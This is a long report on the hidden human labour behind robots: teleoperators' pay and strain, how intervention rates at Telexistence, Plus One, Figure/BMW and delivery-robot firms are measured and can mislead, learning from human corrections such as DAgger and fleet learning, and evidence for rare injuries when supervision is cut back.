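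Many of the operators have computer engineering degrees, and their jobs are insecure, according to *편의점과 로보택시, 노동의 자동화란?*, a Korean commentary in OhmyNews. They also have to work nights. Moving the work to Manila lowers wage costs, but Manila is only one hour behind Tokyo, so the night shift remains a night shift. An office in Europe or the Americas could cover those hours during the day.

### Pain and sickness at the controls

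Physical strain depends on whether the operator clicks, uses a joystick or moves their whole body. The Los Angeles Times interviewed Fernando Flores, a "senior robotic pilot" at the San Francisco start-up Encord, who can spend eight hours a day making robot arms pour the same cup of coffee. He says the repetition can cause discomfort. He produces training data rather than rescuing robots in use, but his movements resemble those of someone teleoperating an arm all day. Encord plans a teleoperation centre in Hayward, California, for robots that get stuck. Its co-founder says the company can later move that work to cheaper places abroad or in the Midwest.

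The heaviest demands on record are at Tesla. In 2024 it advertised for people to collect movement data for its Optimus humanoid, offering up to $48 an hour and asking for applicants who could walk for more than seven hours a day (Fortune, 2024). They also had to carry up to 30 pounds and wear a VR headset for long periods, and the advertisement warned of VR sickness (IoT World Today, *Tesla Pays $48 an Hour for Motion Capture to Develop Humanoid Robot*, 2024).

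Workers reported neck and back pain and severe motion sickness after seven-hour shifts, according to DigiconAsia's *Academic report reveals hidden human labor in humanoid-robot demos* (2026). The account comes from a magazine investigation by MIT Technology Review, not an academic study as the title suggests, so it gives no figure for how many workers were affected. The lowest reported Tesla wage, $25 an hour, is more than 12 times the highest in Manila.

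VR sickness arises when the wearer sees movement that the inner ear does not sense. In the 2026 telepresence experiment, sickness scores stayed low with every interface, which seems to contradict the reports from Tesla, but laboratory sessions rarely last close to seven hours, and participants who feel ill can stop. *Unwinding Rotations Reduces VR Sickness in Nonsimulated Immersive Telepresence* (2025) reduced sickness through design, by removing the robot's own turns from what the wearer sees. A headset worn for a minute to pick up a can should cause much less trouble than one worn all day, but a shop robot's operator may have to put it on many times a shift.

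### Who watches the operators

Remote work is easy to monitor because every command passes through a computer. At a Beijing studio where people wear sensors and repeat household chores, large screens show each worker's productivity and accuracy, and the daily target is 160 recorded movements. Hindustan Times' *China's new robot-training jobs pay up to $900 a month* says a day shift there pays 120 yuan ($18) and that many workers reportedly quit within weeks. Most of these people do not control a robot, so their conditions are only a rough guide to an operator's. Staff at the Shenzhen start-up IO-AI Tech do work that is closer to an operator's. University of Georgia's *Operating a Humanoid With Your Body Is a Hot Job* describes how they use headsets, hand controllers and motion trackers to steer humanoids intended for factories and shops.

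Tools that measure attention could make monitoring more intrusive. Some Attune participants worried about privacy, and Zhou and colleagues warn that employers could use gaze recordings for workplace surveillance. They recommend limiting who can see the data and deleting it after the set-up session. Employers may not need an eye tracker, because researchers in the 2025 arm study inferred people's emotions from the robot's movements, which any teleoperation system already records.

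Constant notifications are another source of strain. *Is Robot Labor Labor?* (2026) draws on observations of and interviews with people who work with delivery robots. One shop worker said that if they do not open the robot's lid in time, the app keeps beeping and then someone phones. The robots' operators, who were on site, had to hide in nearby buildings and come out only when a customer struggled.

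Humanoid demonstrations also often rely on trained operators. In Just Tech's *Behind the Curtain*, an observer describes operators standing out of sight behind the stage, after intensive training that nobody mentioned.

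## How often people intervene in working deployments

If a picking arm makes 6,000 picks in a ten-hour shift and an operator helps it 60 times for 30 seconds each, the company can truthfully report one intervention per 100 picks, six per robot-hour, or 60 per shift. It can also report that the arm needed help for 5% of its operating time. The company could therefore advertise the arm as either 99% or 95% autonomous, and a reader who saw both figures would probably think they described different machines.

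### Why published rates are hard to compare

Interventions per pick measure how well the software handles the goods. Interventions per robot-hour are more useful for planning staff, but that rate falls when robots stand idle, so a quiet week can be mistaken for an improvement in the software. The share of operating time spent on interventions also reflects how long each one takes. Makers of delivery robots sometimes report the share of distance that a person drove, and some companies report only the number of robots per operator.

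Companies also define interventions differently. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*, the company's account of running a humanoid robot in a car plant, defines an intervention as any occasion when a person has to pause or reset the robot. Plus One Robotics' remote operators help a robot by clicking on a parcel, which does neither, so their help might not count under Figure's definition. But Plus One's total of remote interventions omits jams that a worker clears at the arm.

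Success rates are a poor substitute for intervention rates because a robot can fail without anyone intervening. For example, it may drop a can and pick it up again without help. It may also leave the can on the floor without anyone noticing, in which case it needed help but the intervention rate does not change.

A remote intervention passes through a computer that can log it, but on-site help, such as a shop assistant straightening a bottle, goes unrecorded unless the company asks staff to write it down. Intervention rates also depend on the period measured, since a company can start counting after the difficult first weeks or send its robots out only when conditions suit them. Nearly all the published figures come from companies that sell the robots or the service. They may well be accurate, but outsiders usually can't check them.

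### Store robots run from Manila

Telexistence's restocking arms, used in over 300 shops, reportedly need human help 4% of the time. Press accounts don't make clear whether this is a share of operating time or of items. Holistic News reports that the arms are fully autonomous 96% of the time, while RoboHorizon's *Japan's Store Robots Get Human Pilots From Afar* (2025) reports that the software fails in about 4% of cases.

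In practice, needing help with 4% of items is very different from needing help 4% of the time. Telexistence estimates that a busy shop restocks more than 1,000 drinks a day, according to NVIDIA, whose technology the robots use. If the robot needs help with 4% of 1,000 drinks, people intervene 40 times a day. If it needs help for 4% of a 24-hour day, people spend about 58 minutes helping it, over any number of interventions.

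Both readings of the 4% figure are hard to reconcile with the Rest of World report excerpted by Human Progress, in which someone only "occasionally" puts on a headset. If 300 robots each needed help 4% of the time, about 12 would be getting it at any moment, keeping nearly all of the roughly 14 operators on duty busy. If the robots needed help with 4% of drinks, operators would have to step in 12,000 times a day across 300 busy shops, or 500 times an hour. Perhaps operators resolve most cases with a few clicks, or the average shop sells far fewer drinks than a busy one. The 4% could also refer to something else, such as the share of restocking rounds in which anything went wrong.

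NVIDIA reported earlier that the system restocks drinks automatically more than 98% of the time. The later 4% intervention rate doesn't show that the robots have become worse. Failures could still be below 2% if operators also step in when the robot would have succeeded alone. The two figures may also be percentages of different things.

The 4% figure will soon be out of date. Telexistence is testing a newer robot, TX Ghost, at selected 7-Eleven shops in Tokyo. FamilyMart's next robots, which put fallen bottles back by themselves, can each restock up to 1,800 drinks a day, according to *日 패밀리마트, 피지컬 AI 로봇 도입*, a Korean news report that cites the broadcaster NHK. If 4% of those drinks needed human help, each robot would need 72 interventions a day. If the robot handled half of these itself, the intervention rate would fall to 2%. That would save labour, but the robot would be no better at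 placing bottles.

### Picking arms with remote help

Plus One Robotics' published total of 3.8 million remote interventions on 60 robots does not include the number of picks or a clear period. That is about 63,000 interventions per robot. If they all fell within one year, each robot had about 174 a day, or 11 an hour over a 16-hour working day. The intervention rate would then be 1.8% of picks at 600 picks an hour, or 0.9% at 1,200. If the total covers three years, these rates fall to 0.6% and 0.3%. The rate could therefore be anywhere from 0.3% to 1.8%, and different assumptions about working hours would widen the range.

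Even 11 interventions per robot-hour would take only about a minute of an operator's time if each lasted five or six seconds. For picking arms, the length of an intervention can matter more than how often it happens.

The larger omission from the 3.8 million is on-site work. By Plus One's estimates, each visit to the robot costs as much as 20 remote interventions. If on-site staff had to clear a jam or change a suction cup once for every 20 remote interventions, those visits would account for half the total cost of help.

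### Figure 02 at BMW's Spartanburg plant

The humanoid robot Figure 02 worked in the body shop of BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, in 2025. It took sheet-metal parts from racks or bins and placed three of them on a welding fixture, within a tolerance of 5 mm. Conventional robot arms then did the welding. Figure set three targets:

- a full cycle of 84 seconds, of which loading could take 37 seconds
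- all three parts correctly placed in more than 99% of cycles per shift
- no interventions during a shift, counting every time a person had to pause or reset the robot

Figure has published these targets along with totals for parts, hours and cars, but not the number of interventions. Assembly Magazine's *Humanoid Robots Complete Trial Project at BMW Assembly Plant* (2025) notes that the company shared no data on how well the robots met any of the three goals. Some later online accounts nevertheless present the targets as results. Figure writes that "every intervention logged" helped to shape the next model, so interventions evidently occurred and the company could publish the count.

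The accuracy and intervention targets are harder to meet together than they look. A ten-hour shift fits about 430 cycles of 84 seconds. If 1% of them fail, there are about four failures per shift. If the failures are spread at random, only about one shift in 75 would have none (0.99⁴³⁰ ≈ 0.013).

A robot could therefore barely meet the 99% target and still have no interventions, but only if its failures did not lead to a pause or reset. The robot might detect a crooked part and correct it. On-site staff might straighten the part while the robot kept working, which would not count as an intervention under Figure's definition. Or the badly placed part might go through to the welding robots, which would be worse than an intervention. If every failure needed a person, the robot would have to succeed in about 99.99% of cycles for 95% of shifts to have no interventions. That is roughly one failure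 every 8,400 cycles, or about every 20 shifts.

At three parts per cycle, the published total of 90,000 parts comes to 30,000 cycles, which matches the 30,000 cars. Over 1,250 hours of running time, that is one cycle every 150 seconds, compared with a target of 84 seconds. At the target speed, the cycles would have taken 700 hours, which leaves 550 hours unexplained in the announcement. This does not prove that the robot was slow, because it could load only after the door of the welding fixture opened and may have spent much of the time waiting for the line. The running time may also include tests.

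At the average pace, a ten-hour shift had about 240 cycles, so the 99% target would have allowed two or three failures per shift, or 300 over the deployment. Figure describes an 11-month deployment and BMW Group a ten-month one, but 1,250 hours is equivalent to 125 ten-hour shifts, or 25 working weeks. This fits the "six months of daily runtime" that Figure also mentions. Assembly Magazine reports that there were two robots. If the 1,250 hours are their combined total, the regular work may have covered an even shorter period.

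### What BMW and other companies did with humanoids in 2026

In February 2026, BMW called the Spartanburg pilot a success and repeated the totals, again without an intervention count. It said that movements trained in the laboratory carried over to stable shift work faster than expected. The announcement also described a first European pilot at BMW's Leipzig plant with AEON, a wheeled humanoid made by Hexagon Robotics. BMW first tested AEON at the plant in December 2025, planned another test from April 2026, and scheduled the pilot for the summer, in battery assembly and component manufacturing.

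In June, BMW Group (2026) announced that the successor model, Figure 03, would start work at Spartanburg. The robot sorts parts from large containers into a trolley, in the order the assembly line needs them. This is harder than loading a fixture, because the parts may have shifted or be covering one another in the container. The announcement includes no performance figures, and Figure's *F.03 Arrives at BMW* (2026) calls the work a "first demonstration" of the robot in a logistics workflow there.

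A BMW spokesperson told Automotive Logistics, in *Figuring out humanoid logistics at Spartanburg*, that the company was still validating the application and gathering experience, and would not give target quantities. In August, a photo caption in The Star's *Robots that walk and talk are coming to car factories* (2026) still described the humanoids at Spartanburg as undergoing field tests. The Automotive Logistics article also reports that Figure 03 works for four to five hours before another robot takes over while it charges. A ten-hour shift would therefore include one or two handovers. A company could reasonably record human help with a handover as either routine work or an intervention, but it would have to say which.

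The largest plan for warehouses is also conditional. In November 2026, the logistics company GXO and the robot maker Apptronik agreed to expand their trials of Apptronik's humanoid, Apollo. According to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026), the trials begin in 2027 and cover picking, packing, sorting and moving cases. The companies intend to deploy up to 1,000 robots over four years, starting in North America in late 2027, if the robots meet agreed targets for productivity, safety and operations, which the article does not give. The plan is not yet evidence of how well Apollo works without help.

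Intervention rates that are tolerable in a pilot become expensive in a fleet of 1,000 robots. If each robot failed four times a shift, as Figure's accuracy target would allow at full speed, people would have to deal with 4,000 failures per shift. Resolving them remotely at 30 seconds each would take 33 hours of work, or about five operators on a ten-hour shift if they were busy 70% of the time. At Plus One's prices, 4,000 remote interventions would cost $10,000, and the same number on site would cost $200,000. Those prices come from picking arms, and a humanoid that has fallen over is more likely to need someone beside it. The share of failures that remote operators can resolve may therefore matter as much to the customer as the failure rate.

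GXO would get the robots as a service instead of buying them. In such an arrangement, the contract determines whether the supplier or the warehouse pays for human interventions. If the supplier pays only for remote operators, it has little reason to count interventions by the warehouse's own staff.

### Forklifts, yard trucks and container cranes

Third Wave Automation's ratio of ten forklifts per operator does not show how often the operator intervenes. Each truck can get an average of six minutes of the operator's time an hour, which could be a single rescue or twelve of 30 seconds each. A count of remote interventions will also miss cases where an employee climbs on and drives a truck round a fallen pallet.

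An intervention rate is meaningless for a yard truck that someone drives remotely all day, because the whole shift could count as one intervention. The share of operating time under remote control is a better measure, and it was close to 100% for the truck that Phantom Auto's driver steered in Atlanta. If a later system drove between docks by itself and left only the reversing to an operator, that share would fall, reflecting the improvement, but the number of interventions would rise from one per shift to one per trailer.

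Planned handovers to a human operator and unplanned rescues need separate counts. At automated container terminals, for example, a crane can move containers within the stack by itself, but a remote operator often places a container on a waiting lorry or lifts it off, because the lorry's position varies and its driver may be nearby. Suppose half of all moves involve a lorry and an operator finishes each of those. The intervention rate would be 50% of moves even though nothing had failed. If the crane also needed unplanned help with one move in 100, that unplanned rate could double to 2% and the combined rate would still be about 50%.

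### Delivery robots and the people who follow them

Delivery robots work on pavements, where outsiders can watch them, which is rarely possible in a warehouse. Their makers also publish figures on human intervention. Sacra's *One Operator Manages Many Robots*, an analysis for investors, reports Starship's claim that its fleet runs autonomously more than 99% of the time. Serve aims for operators to drive less than 5% of the miles. Coco wants each operator to handle several robots and can transfer control in under 300 milliseconds.

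These figures can't be ranked because they measure different things. Suppose a robot travels 100 km, of which a person drives 5 km. If it moves at 5 km/h by itself and 2 km/h under teleoperation, the person drives for 2.5 of the 21.5 hours, so teleoperation accounts for 5% of the distance but 12% of the driving time. If the robot also spends as many hours parked as driving, and the company counts the parked hours as autonomous, the share drops to 6%. Coco's 300 milliseconds is how quickly control can pass to an operator, who still has to understand the street before doing anything useful.

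All of these measures concern remote operators. *Is Robot Labor Labor?*, a 2026 field study by EunJeong Cheon and Do Yeon Shin, also covers people who encounter the robots on the street. The researchers spent more than 120 hours over two weeks in two districts of Seoul where delivery robots had been running for at least 18 months. They walked alongside the robots, interviewed operators and the owners and staff of 15 businesses, and spoke informally with more than 30 people who regularly share space with the robots, such as couriers and building managers.

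They found that field operators were quietly following robots that appeared to travel alone. The operators wore casual clothes and face masks to blend in, and used phones and controllers to adjust routes and speed and deal with technical faults. In the mornings they drove the robots by hand to their waiting positions. After deliveries, they photographed the robots' displays to record data such as distance travelled. A robot with its own attendant could have a remote intervention rate of zero and still save no labour.

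Shop staff did some of the work too, loading the food, confirming orders in a separate app, and dividing large orders between several robots, using an "SOS" button to call extra ones. Passers-by also intervened, but no statistics counted their help. One shopkeeper described how a robot blocked by a parked bicycle waits until somebody moves it.

Some shops also stopped accepting robot deliveries at peak hours because they were too busy to load the robots. If the robots are parked during those hours, they avoid some of the crowds that would cause the most trouble, so an intervention rate calculated from the remaining trips will be too low for a service that runs all day.

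Cheon and Shin did not count interventions, so readers cannot calculate from their paper how often a robot would have stopped without its follower. Two weeks in two publicly supported test districts may also not be typical of commercial services elsewhere. A building manager told them that when he sees a young man following a robot, he knows it is "a test day", which suggests that followers were not always there. Still, the study shows that a robot travelling down a street with no visible driver is weak evidence of autonomy, and that on-site help can be substantial without appearing in a published figure.

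Pavements also differ from warehouses, which have no curious pedestrians and whose staff can learn to keep the aisles clear. But warehouse workers can get into the habit of freeing stuck robots as they walk past, and they have less reason than a researcher to record it.

### What an independent measurement would have to record

Cheon and Shin suggest requiring companies to report intervention rates and working conditions publicly. Such a rule would help only if it specified how to calculate the rates, because otherwise each company above could use a different method and still comply.

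A record of how often people intervene would have to state the amount of work done, in picks or cycles as well as robot-hours, and cover every robot, including those the company withdrew for repairs. It would also have to include work the company kept away from the robots, since an arm performs better if someone removes the awkward parcels first. It would need a measurement period and a definition of failure fixed before the count began.

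For each intervention, someone would record when the robot first needed help, when help began and when normal work resumed. They would also note whether the person who helped was remote, on site or a passer-by, what that person did, and whether the handover was planned. In another column, they would describe the likely outcome if nobody had acted, so that lost output and prevented injuries could be counted separately. Failures the robot corrected itself and failures people discovered only afterwards need their own counts.

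An auditor could check the company's log by watching a random selection of hours, in person or on video. Suppose the log shows 40 interventions in those hours and the auditor counts 50, with 36 appearing in both. The log then contains 72% of the interventions the auditor saw. If it contains the same share of all interventions, the true number was about 40/0.72, or 56, and the auditor missed about six. This estimate assumes that the log and the auditor miss events independently. Both may miss quick acts by on-site staff, such as nudging a box, in which case the true number would be higher. Staff may also behave differently when watched, so the auditor should not announce the hours in advance.

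### The published figures

| Machine and task | Period | Measure | Figure | Who measured it | What is left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telexistence arms restocking drinks | Reported in October 2025 | Help from operators | About 4% | Not stated in press reports | The base, length of each rescue, help from shop staff |
| The same, earlier figure | Not stated | Drinks restocked automatically | Over 98% | Not stated; published by NVIDIA | How many failures needed a person |
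| Plus One picking arms | Unclear, possibly 2023 | Remote interventions on 60 robots | 3.8 million | The company | Number of picks, robot-hours, on-site help |
| Figure 02 loading sheet metal at BMW | 2025, about 1,250 hours | Pauses or resets by a person per shift | Target of zero, result not published | Figure | The count itself, and help without a pause or reset |
| Third Wave forklifts moving goods | 2026 claim | Forklifts per operator | Up to 10 | The company | Number and length of rescues, driving by on-site staff |
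| Starship delivery robots | Not stated | Share of time running autonomously | Over 99% | The company, quoted by Sacra | Whether parked time counts, help on the street |
| Serve delivery robots | Not stated | Share of miles driven by operators | Target of under 5% | The company, quoted by Sacra | The result, time spent, help on the street |
| Delivery robots in two Seoul districts | Two weeks of fieldwork | Observation and interviews | No count, but staff followed robots | Cheon and Shin | Number of interventions, share of trips with a follower |

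## Training robots on interventions and cutting back supervision

Recordings of operators' interventions can help prevent later failures. Suppose a robot running a learned policy reaches for a bottle and closes its gripper too early. The operator takes over, backs the arm away, grasps the bottle and returns control to the policy. Throughout, the system records the camera images, the movements and whether the operator or the policy was in control. Engineers add the operator's movements to the training data, retrain the policy and install the new version on the robots. The operator then corrects any remaining mistakes.

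Taking over in mid-movement is awkward if the operator's controls and the robot's arm are in different positions. *I3L* (Ai, Luey and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that avoids this with small motorised arms that copy the robot's movements while it works alone. When the operator touches a handle, the robot starts following the small arms, which already match its position. The software also labels each frame of the recording as a correction, the robot's own movement or one of the 15 frames before a takeover, so engineers can choose later which frames to train on.

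### Why demonstrations leave gaps

Engineers usually train the first version of a policy on demonstrations, in which people teleoperate the robot through the task. Fernando Flores, the robot pilot who pours coffee all day, told the Los Angeles Times that he deletes the record of any attempt in which he spills. The remaining data shows how to pour coffee, but not what to do after a mistake.

A small error can grow. If the arm starts slightly too far to the left, the camera shows a view that no demonstration contains, so the next movement is more likely to be wrong too. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) show in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that a policy can make as many as T²ε mistakes in a run of T steps if it errs with probability ε per step in the situations that the demonstrations cover. With an error rate of one in 1,000 and 100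 steps, that is up to 10 mistakes per run, compared with an average of 0.1 if mistakes had no effect on later steps.

Their remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, which collects training data in the situations that the policy itself gets into:

1. An expert demonstrates the task, and engineers train a policy on the demonstrations.
2. The policy runs, and the system records the situations it reaches, including those that follow its own mistakes.
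3. The expert labels each situation with the right action.
4. Engineers add these labels to all the earlier data and train a new policy.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 several times and keep the policy that does best in tests.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games and handwriting recognition. They proved that the number of mistakes can grow in proportion to the task's length, T, rather than T², if an expert could recover quickly from any single mistake. That is usually possible when a robot drops a parcel, but not when it crushes one.

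### Who decides on the takeover

In the original DAgger algorithm, the expert labels actions without fully controlling the machine. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) warn in *HG-DAgger* that this can make a real system less safe. It can also make the labels worse, because the machine seems to respond late to the expert's inputs. In their human-gated version, the expert watches the policy and takes full control when it seems necessary. Most recent systems use this method.

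Human gating requires someone to watch the robot the whole time. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) therefore counts every step of one human-gated method as expert time, even when the expert does nothing. In robot-gated methods, the robot signals for a takeover, using triggers like those that call an operator to a stuck robot. *Reward-DAgger* (2026) uses a model that estimates task progress. Over three rounds of 3,000 recorded expert actions each, its policies improved on all four test tasks. However, if the trigger misses a failure, the robot receives no correction, and the failure can persist through every round of retraining.

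### Learning across a fleet

Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fleet-DAgger*, extended the idea to many robots that run the same policy and share a smaller group of people. They call this interactive fleet learning. A correction to one robot improves the policy for all of them. Software ranks the robots by need and assigns each free person to the highest-ranked robot. Their proposed ranking puts failed robots first, then those where the policy is most uncertain, then those most at risk of failing. Early in training, however, failed robots wait while people teach the others, because resetting a failed robot doesn't improve the policy.

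The team measures success by the return on human effort (ROHE). For M people and N robots, it is

ROHE = (M/N) × total reward / (1 + total human time)

where the reward is a score for the work done. Suppose two people help 20 robots for 500 minutes while the robots make 10,000 picks. With one point per pick, the ROHE is 0.1 × 10,000/501, or about 2.0. If the robots later make 9,000 picks with 250 minutes of help, it rises to 3.6, although they do less work. The measure also leaves out time that people spend watching without helping, and an injury lowers it only if the designer gives injuries a negative score.

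In simulations with 100 robots, the proposed ranking achieved up to 8.8 times the ROHE of the comparison methods. Robohub's *Interactive fleet learning* (2023), an account of the same work, describes a physical test in which four arms in two laboratories pushed blocks while two people at a third site helped by keyboard. The results broadly matched the simulations.

### What corrections achieve now

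Most recent work applies corrections to vision-language-action models (VLAs). The largest gains come from policies that can already do part of a task. Ai and colleagues tested eight tasks, using VLAs for five and smaller policies for the other three. Their initial policies succeeded in 25.6% of attempts on average. Adding 100 demonstrations per task raised this to 58.3%, while adding 100 runs with corrections, collected over four rounds, raised it to 93.9%. Four of the tasks took about 83 seconds each, so 100 runs of one of them took a little over two hours, and the operator was in control for only part of that time.

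Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Bimanual Household Manipulation from 1,500 hours of Demonstrations to On-Policy Corrections*, found that adding demonstrations eventually stopped improving a clothes-folding policy. It succeeded 34% of the time after 30 hours of demonstrations, 84% after 120 and 82% after 160. Three rounds of corrections raised the success rate of a different version from 58% to 93%, but that version had learned ten sub-tasks at once, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

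*SOP* (2026) is the work closest to the store robots in Tokyo. It describes a fleet of two-armed robots from the Chinese company AgiBot that send their recordings to a central computer and receive an updated policy within seconds to tens of seconds. For a policy that restocked groceries, 80 hours of extra demonstrations raised the success rate only from 57.6% to 61.2%, while three hours of running with corrections raised it from 57.1% to 80.0%. Those three hours amount to 12 robot-hours if all four robots in that set of experiments were running, still far less than 80. In the main test, ten robots trained for three hours and reached success rates of 94 to 98% on restocking, laundry and box assembly.

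| Source | Task | Corrections added | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ai and colleagues | Eight tasks, average | 100 runs per task | 25.6% | 93.9% |
| Ai and colleagues | Inserting a peg | 100 runs | 28% | 92% |
| Xu and colleagues | Folding clothes | Three rounds | 58% | 93% |
| *SOP* | Restocking groceries | Three hours of running | 57.1% | 80.0% |

*RaC* (2025) reports better results than earlier methods with a tenth of the data collection time, by training on takeovers in which people both recover from a mistake and correct it. *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training* (2026) found that, for robots with multi-fingered hands, training on corrections worked better than training on the same number of demonstrations on four tasks. In *OopsieRecover* (2026), a vision-language model turns five to eight corrections into a reusable rule, such as not tilting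 a mug while placing it. The robots got 61.0% of the way through real tasks on average, compared with 35.1% with the next best method.

Success in over 90% of attempts is good for a laboratory, but a warehouse arm making 25 picks a minute would need help more than once a minute if it failed on one pick in 20. The tests are also small. Ai and colleagues ran each real task 25 times, and 23 successes in 25 are compatible with a true success rate from about 74% to 99%. Industrial tasks may be harder to learn. *PACER* (2026), which deals with taking products apart, lists varied products, few demonstrations and expensive real-world tests among the difficulties.

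### Corrections that teach the wrong thing

Operators do not always make good corrections. They may grip a part badly or hand back control too soon because another robot is waiting, and different operators may solve the same problem differently. *BEE* (2026) addresses some of these problems by estimating how consistent operators are in each direction of movement. If they always lower the gripper to the same height but approach from different sides, the policy has to match the height closely but has more freedom to choose the side. The method succeeded in an average of 91.2% of attempts, compared with 57.5% and 42.1% for two other methods.

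An operator may also take over because the robot is slow, even when it would have succeeded alone, which raises the intervention rate without preventing a failure. If the operator rushes, the policy may learn to rush too. Operators also differ in how readily they step in. In the study by Ai and colleagues, three operators trained a robot to hang mugs. One was in control for 34.6% of the first round and the other two for about 16%.

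Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) at the company Physical Intelligence write in *π∗0.6* that human takeovers disrupt the task, vary in quality even among experts, and do little to improve subtle qualities such as speed. Their method therefore also learns from the robot's own attempts. A second model predicts how many steps remain until success, and the method labels each movement "good" or "bad" by whether it brought success closer than expected. The policy trains on both kinds of movement with their labels, and is instructed to produce good ones when the robot is at work. The method always labels human corrections "good", so it does not filter out bad corrections.

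Each round of training for box assembly used 600 attempts without help and 360 with interventions. After two rounds, the robots assembled twice as many boxes an hour as at the start. About 90% of attempts at folding and at labelling succeeded within ten minutes.

Researchers have found conflicting evidence on whether to train robots on complete corrected runs or only on the corrections. In *Pixel-UMI* (2026), robots that folded boxes and hung up jackets got 79.8% of the way through the task after training on complete corrected runs, and 69.8% after training on the corrections alone. Ai and colleagues found the opposite in a simulated strawberry-picking task, where the success rate was 10.8% after training on everything, including the robot's mistakes, and 92.8% after training on the corrections and original demonstrations. In their other simulated task, which used a large pretrained model,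 the two methods performed almost equally well, so the better method may depend on the type of policy.

Plus One Robotics selects and labels interventions before it trains robots on them, and it leaves some out. Its chief executive, Erik Nieves, gave Robotics 24/7 the example of a box that bursts open and spills its contents. A robot could learn to pick up each item and put it on the conveyor, but the sorting machine further along handles parcels, not loose items, so the warehouse should keep that task away from the robot.

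Nieves also expects new packaging to keep the intervention rate above zero. He says that even software trained on every product in a warehouse would work without operators for only about two days. Suppose 2% of parcels have packaging that is new to the software, and the robot needs help with one in five of them. The intervention rate would then be at least 0.4% of picks, even if the robot handled every other parcel without help. Retraining helps the robot handle each new package, but more new packaging keeps arriving.

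### Rare injuries and the 3/n rule

*DeMaVLA* (2026), which trains robots to handle cloth, treats the intervention rate as a sign of whether a policy needs more corrections. The rate reflects mainly common failures, so it may be a poor guide to whether a company still needs the operator.

Suppose a robot arm needs help six times an hour and seriously injures someone once every 10,000 hours on average. Over 1,250 hours, it needs about 7,500 interventions. If retraining cut these to 750, the improvement would be obvious. If the same retraining also doubled the injury rate, the expected number of injuries over the same period would rise from 0.125 to 0.25. There would still be a 78% chance of no injuries, so the increase would probably go undetected.

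The intervention rate can also fall because people watch less. An operator who goes from watching one robot to watching 15 will notice and correct fewer of each robot's mistakes. If a company reduces supervision and the rate then falls, the lower rate doesn't prove that the reduction was safe.

Hours without a serious event give some evidence about the rate of rare injuries, though less than one might expect. If events occur independently at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of none in n hours is e^(−λn). Setting this to 5% gives λ = 2.996/n, or about 3/n. This is the 95% upper bound, because any higher rate would produce at least one event in more than 95% of such periods.

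Figure's humanoid ran for 1,250 hours at BMW. If no serious event occurred in that time, the 95% upper bound on the rate is 3/1,250 per hour, or about one event in 417 hours. An injury every 42 ten-hour shifts would be intolerable, but 1,250 hours is too short to rule it out. To show that the rate is below one in 100,000 hours, a company would need about 300,000 hours without an event, which would take 100 robots working 16 hours a day just over six months. If one event occurred along the way, the company would need about 474,000 hours in total.

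The hours also have to match the conditions that the company wants to approve. Night hours in an empty aisle are weak evidence about a day shift with people walking past. Hours with an attentive operator are evidence about the robot and operator together. To use them as evidence about the robot alone, someone has to review the interventions and count each one that prevented an injury as a serious event. Three such interventions in 1,250 hours would mean that the robot alone had a serious event about every 417 hours, even though nobody was hurt. Stops by an automatic safety function don't need to be counted this way, because that function stays in place when the operator leaves.

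Companies could get an answer sooner by also counting milder, more frequent events, such as a vehicle passing too close to someone. This works only if those events rise and fall with serious injuries. Retraining can break that link, for example by teaching a forklift to keep its distance from people who are standing while it still fails to detect someone crouching.

### Reducing supervision in stages

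A cautious company would change one thing at a time. Engineers first run a new policy on recordings of past failures and check what it would have done. This is cheap and safe, but a recording can't show what would have happened if the robot had moved differently. A few robots then use the policy while an operator watches each one closely. If that goes well, the operator stops watching constantly and responds only to calls, first in an area without pedestrians and then more widely. More robots get the policy at each stage.

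The company should decide beforehand how many hours each stage lasts and what would end it early. Otherwise it is easy to explain away a bad week. Even after the last stage, someone should watch a random sample of hours, live or on video, to look for failures that don't trigger a call. For a fleet of 100 robots working 16 hours a day, a 5% sample is 560 hours a week, which adds to staffing costs.

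Rollback means returning to the previous policy when the new one does worse. The robots need to keep a copy of the old version and switch only when it is safe. The robots in *SOP* install updates between tasks, which would also suit a rollback. If the products or the gripper have changed since the old policy was last used, it may no longer fit. It is then safer to stop the robots or return to closer supervision.

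Staged release works well for common faults. If five robots each normally need six interventions an hour, they need about 300 in a ten-hour shift, and a rise to 360 would stand out from ordinary variation. But those 50 robot-hours provide almost no evidence about an injury that occurs once in 10,000 hours, and rolling back the release afterwards does not undo the injury.

### How retraining weakens earlier evidence

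Retraining can make a policy worse. In one set of simulated tests by Ai and colleagues, which weighted the corrections differently, success fell from 78.8% after the second round to 37.6% after the third, then returned to 78.8% after the fourth. When Amin and colleagues trained robots to assemble boxes, output per hour dropped after the first round before it doubled. Both drops were large enough to show up in tests, but a change in how a robot behaves around a person lying on the floor probably would not be.

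Training changes many of the numbers inside a policy at once, so a correction for one product can affect unrelated movements. Both teams also restart each round from the same original model instead of adjusting the latest version, which Amin and colleagues found useful for preventing gradual drift. Each round therefore produces a newly trained policy, based on a larger set of data, that may not handle rare situations the way the previous one did.

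The earlier hours are still some evidence if the robot, the site and most of the training data are the same, but there is no agreed formula for how much weight to give them. On the strictest view, the count starts again with each version. A fleet of 100 robots that gets a new policy every week then collects 11,200 hours per version, which can rule out only injury rates above about one in 3,700 hours. With updates every few minutes, no version would run long enough to give useful evidence about rare injuries.

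A company can retrain less often, but known faults then remain for longer. It can also limit what retraining changes, for example by updating the model that finds parcels but not the software that controls speed. EU law addresses machines whose behaviour changes after sale, which may limit how freely a company can retrain. The evidence stays valid longest for equipment that the policy cannot override. For example, retraining does not change a separate scanner that stops a forklift whenever someone steps into its path. Engineers still have to check that the scanner's settings suit the speed at which the new policy drives and the way it carries loads.

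## Safety functions that do not depend on the remote operator

A scanner that stops a forklift is part of a separate safety layer in the machine's controls. A learned policy or a remote operator selects a movement, and ordinary software turns it into motor commands. Meanwhile, a safety controller with its own sensors and a short, fixed program monitors the machine. If the speed, force or position passes a set limit, or someone comes too close, the controller slows or stops the machine, overriding any command from the policy or the operator.

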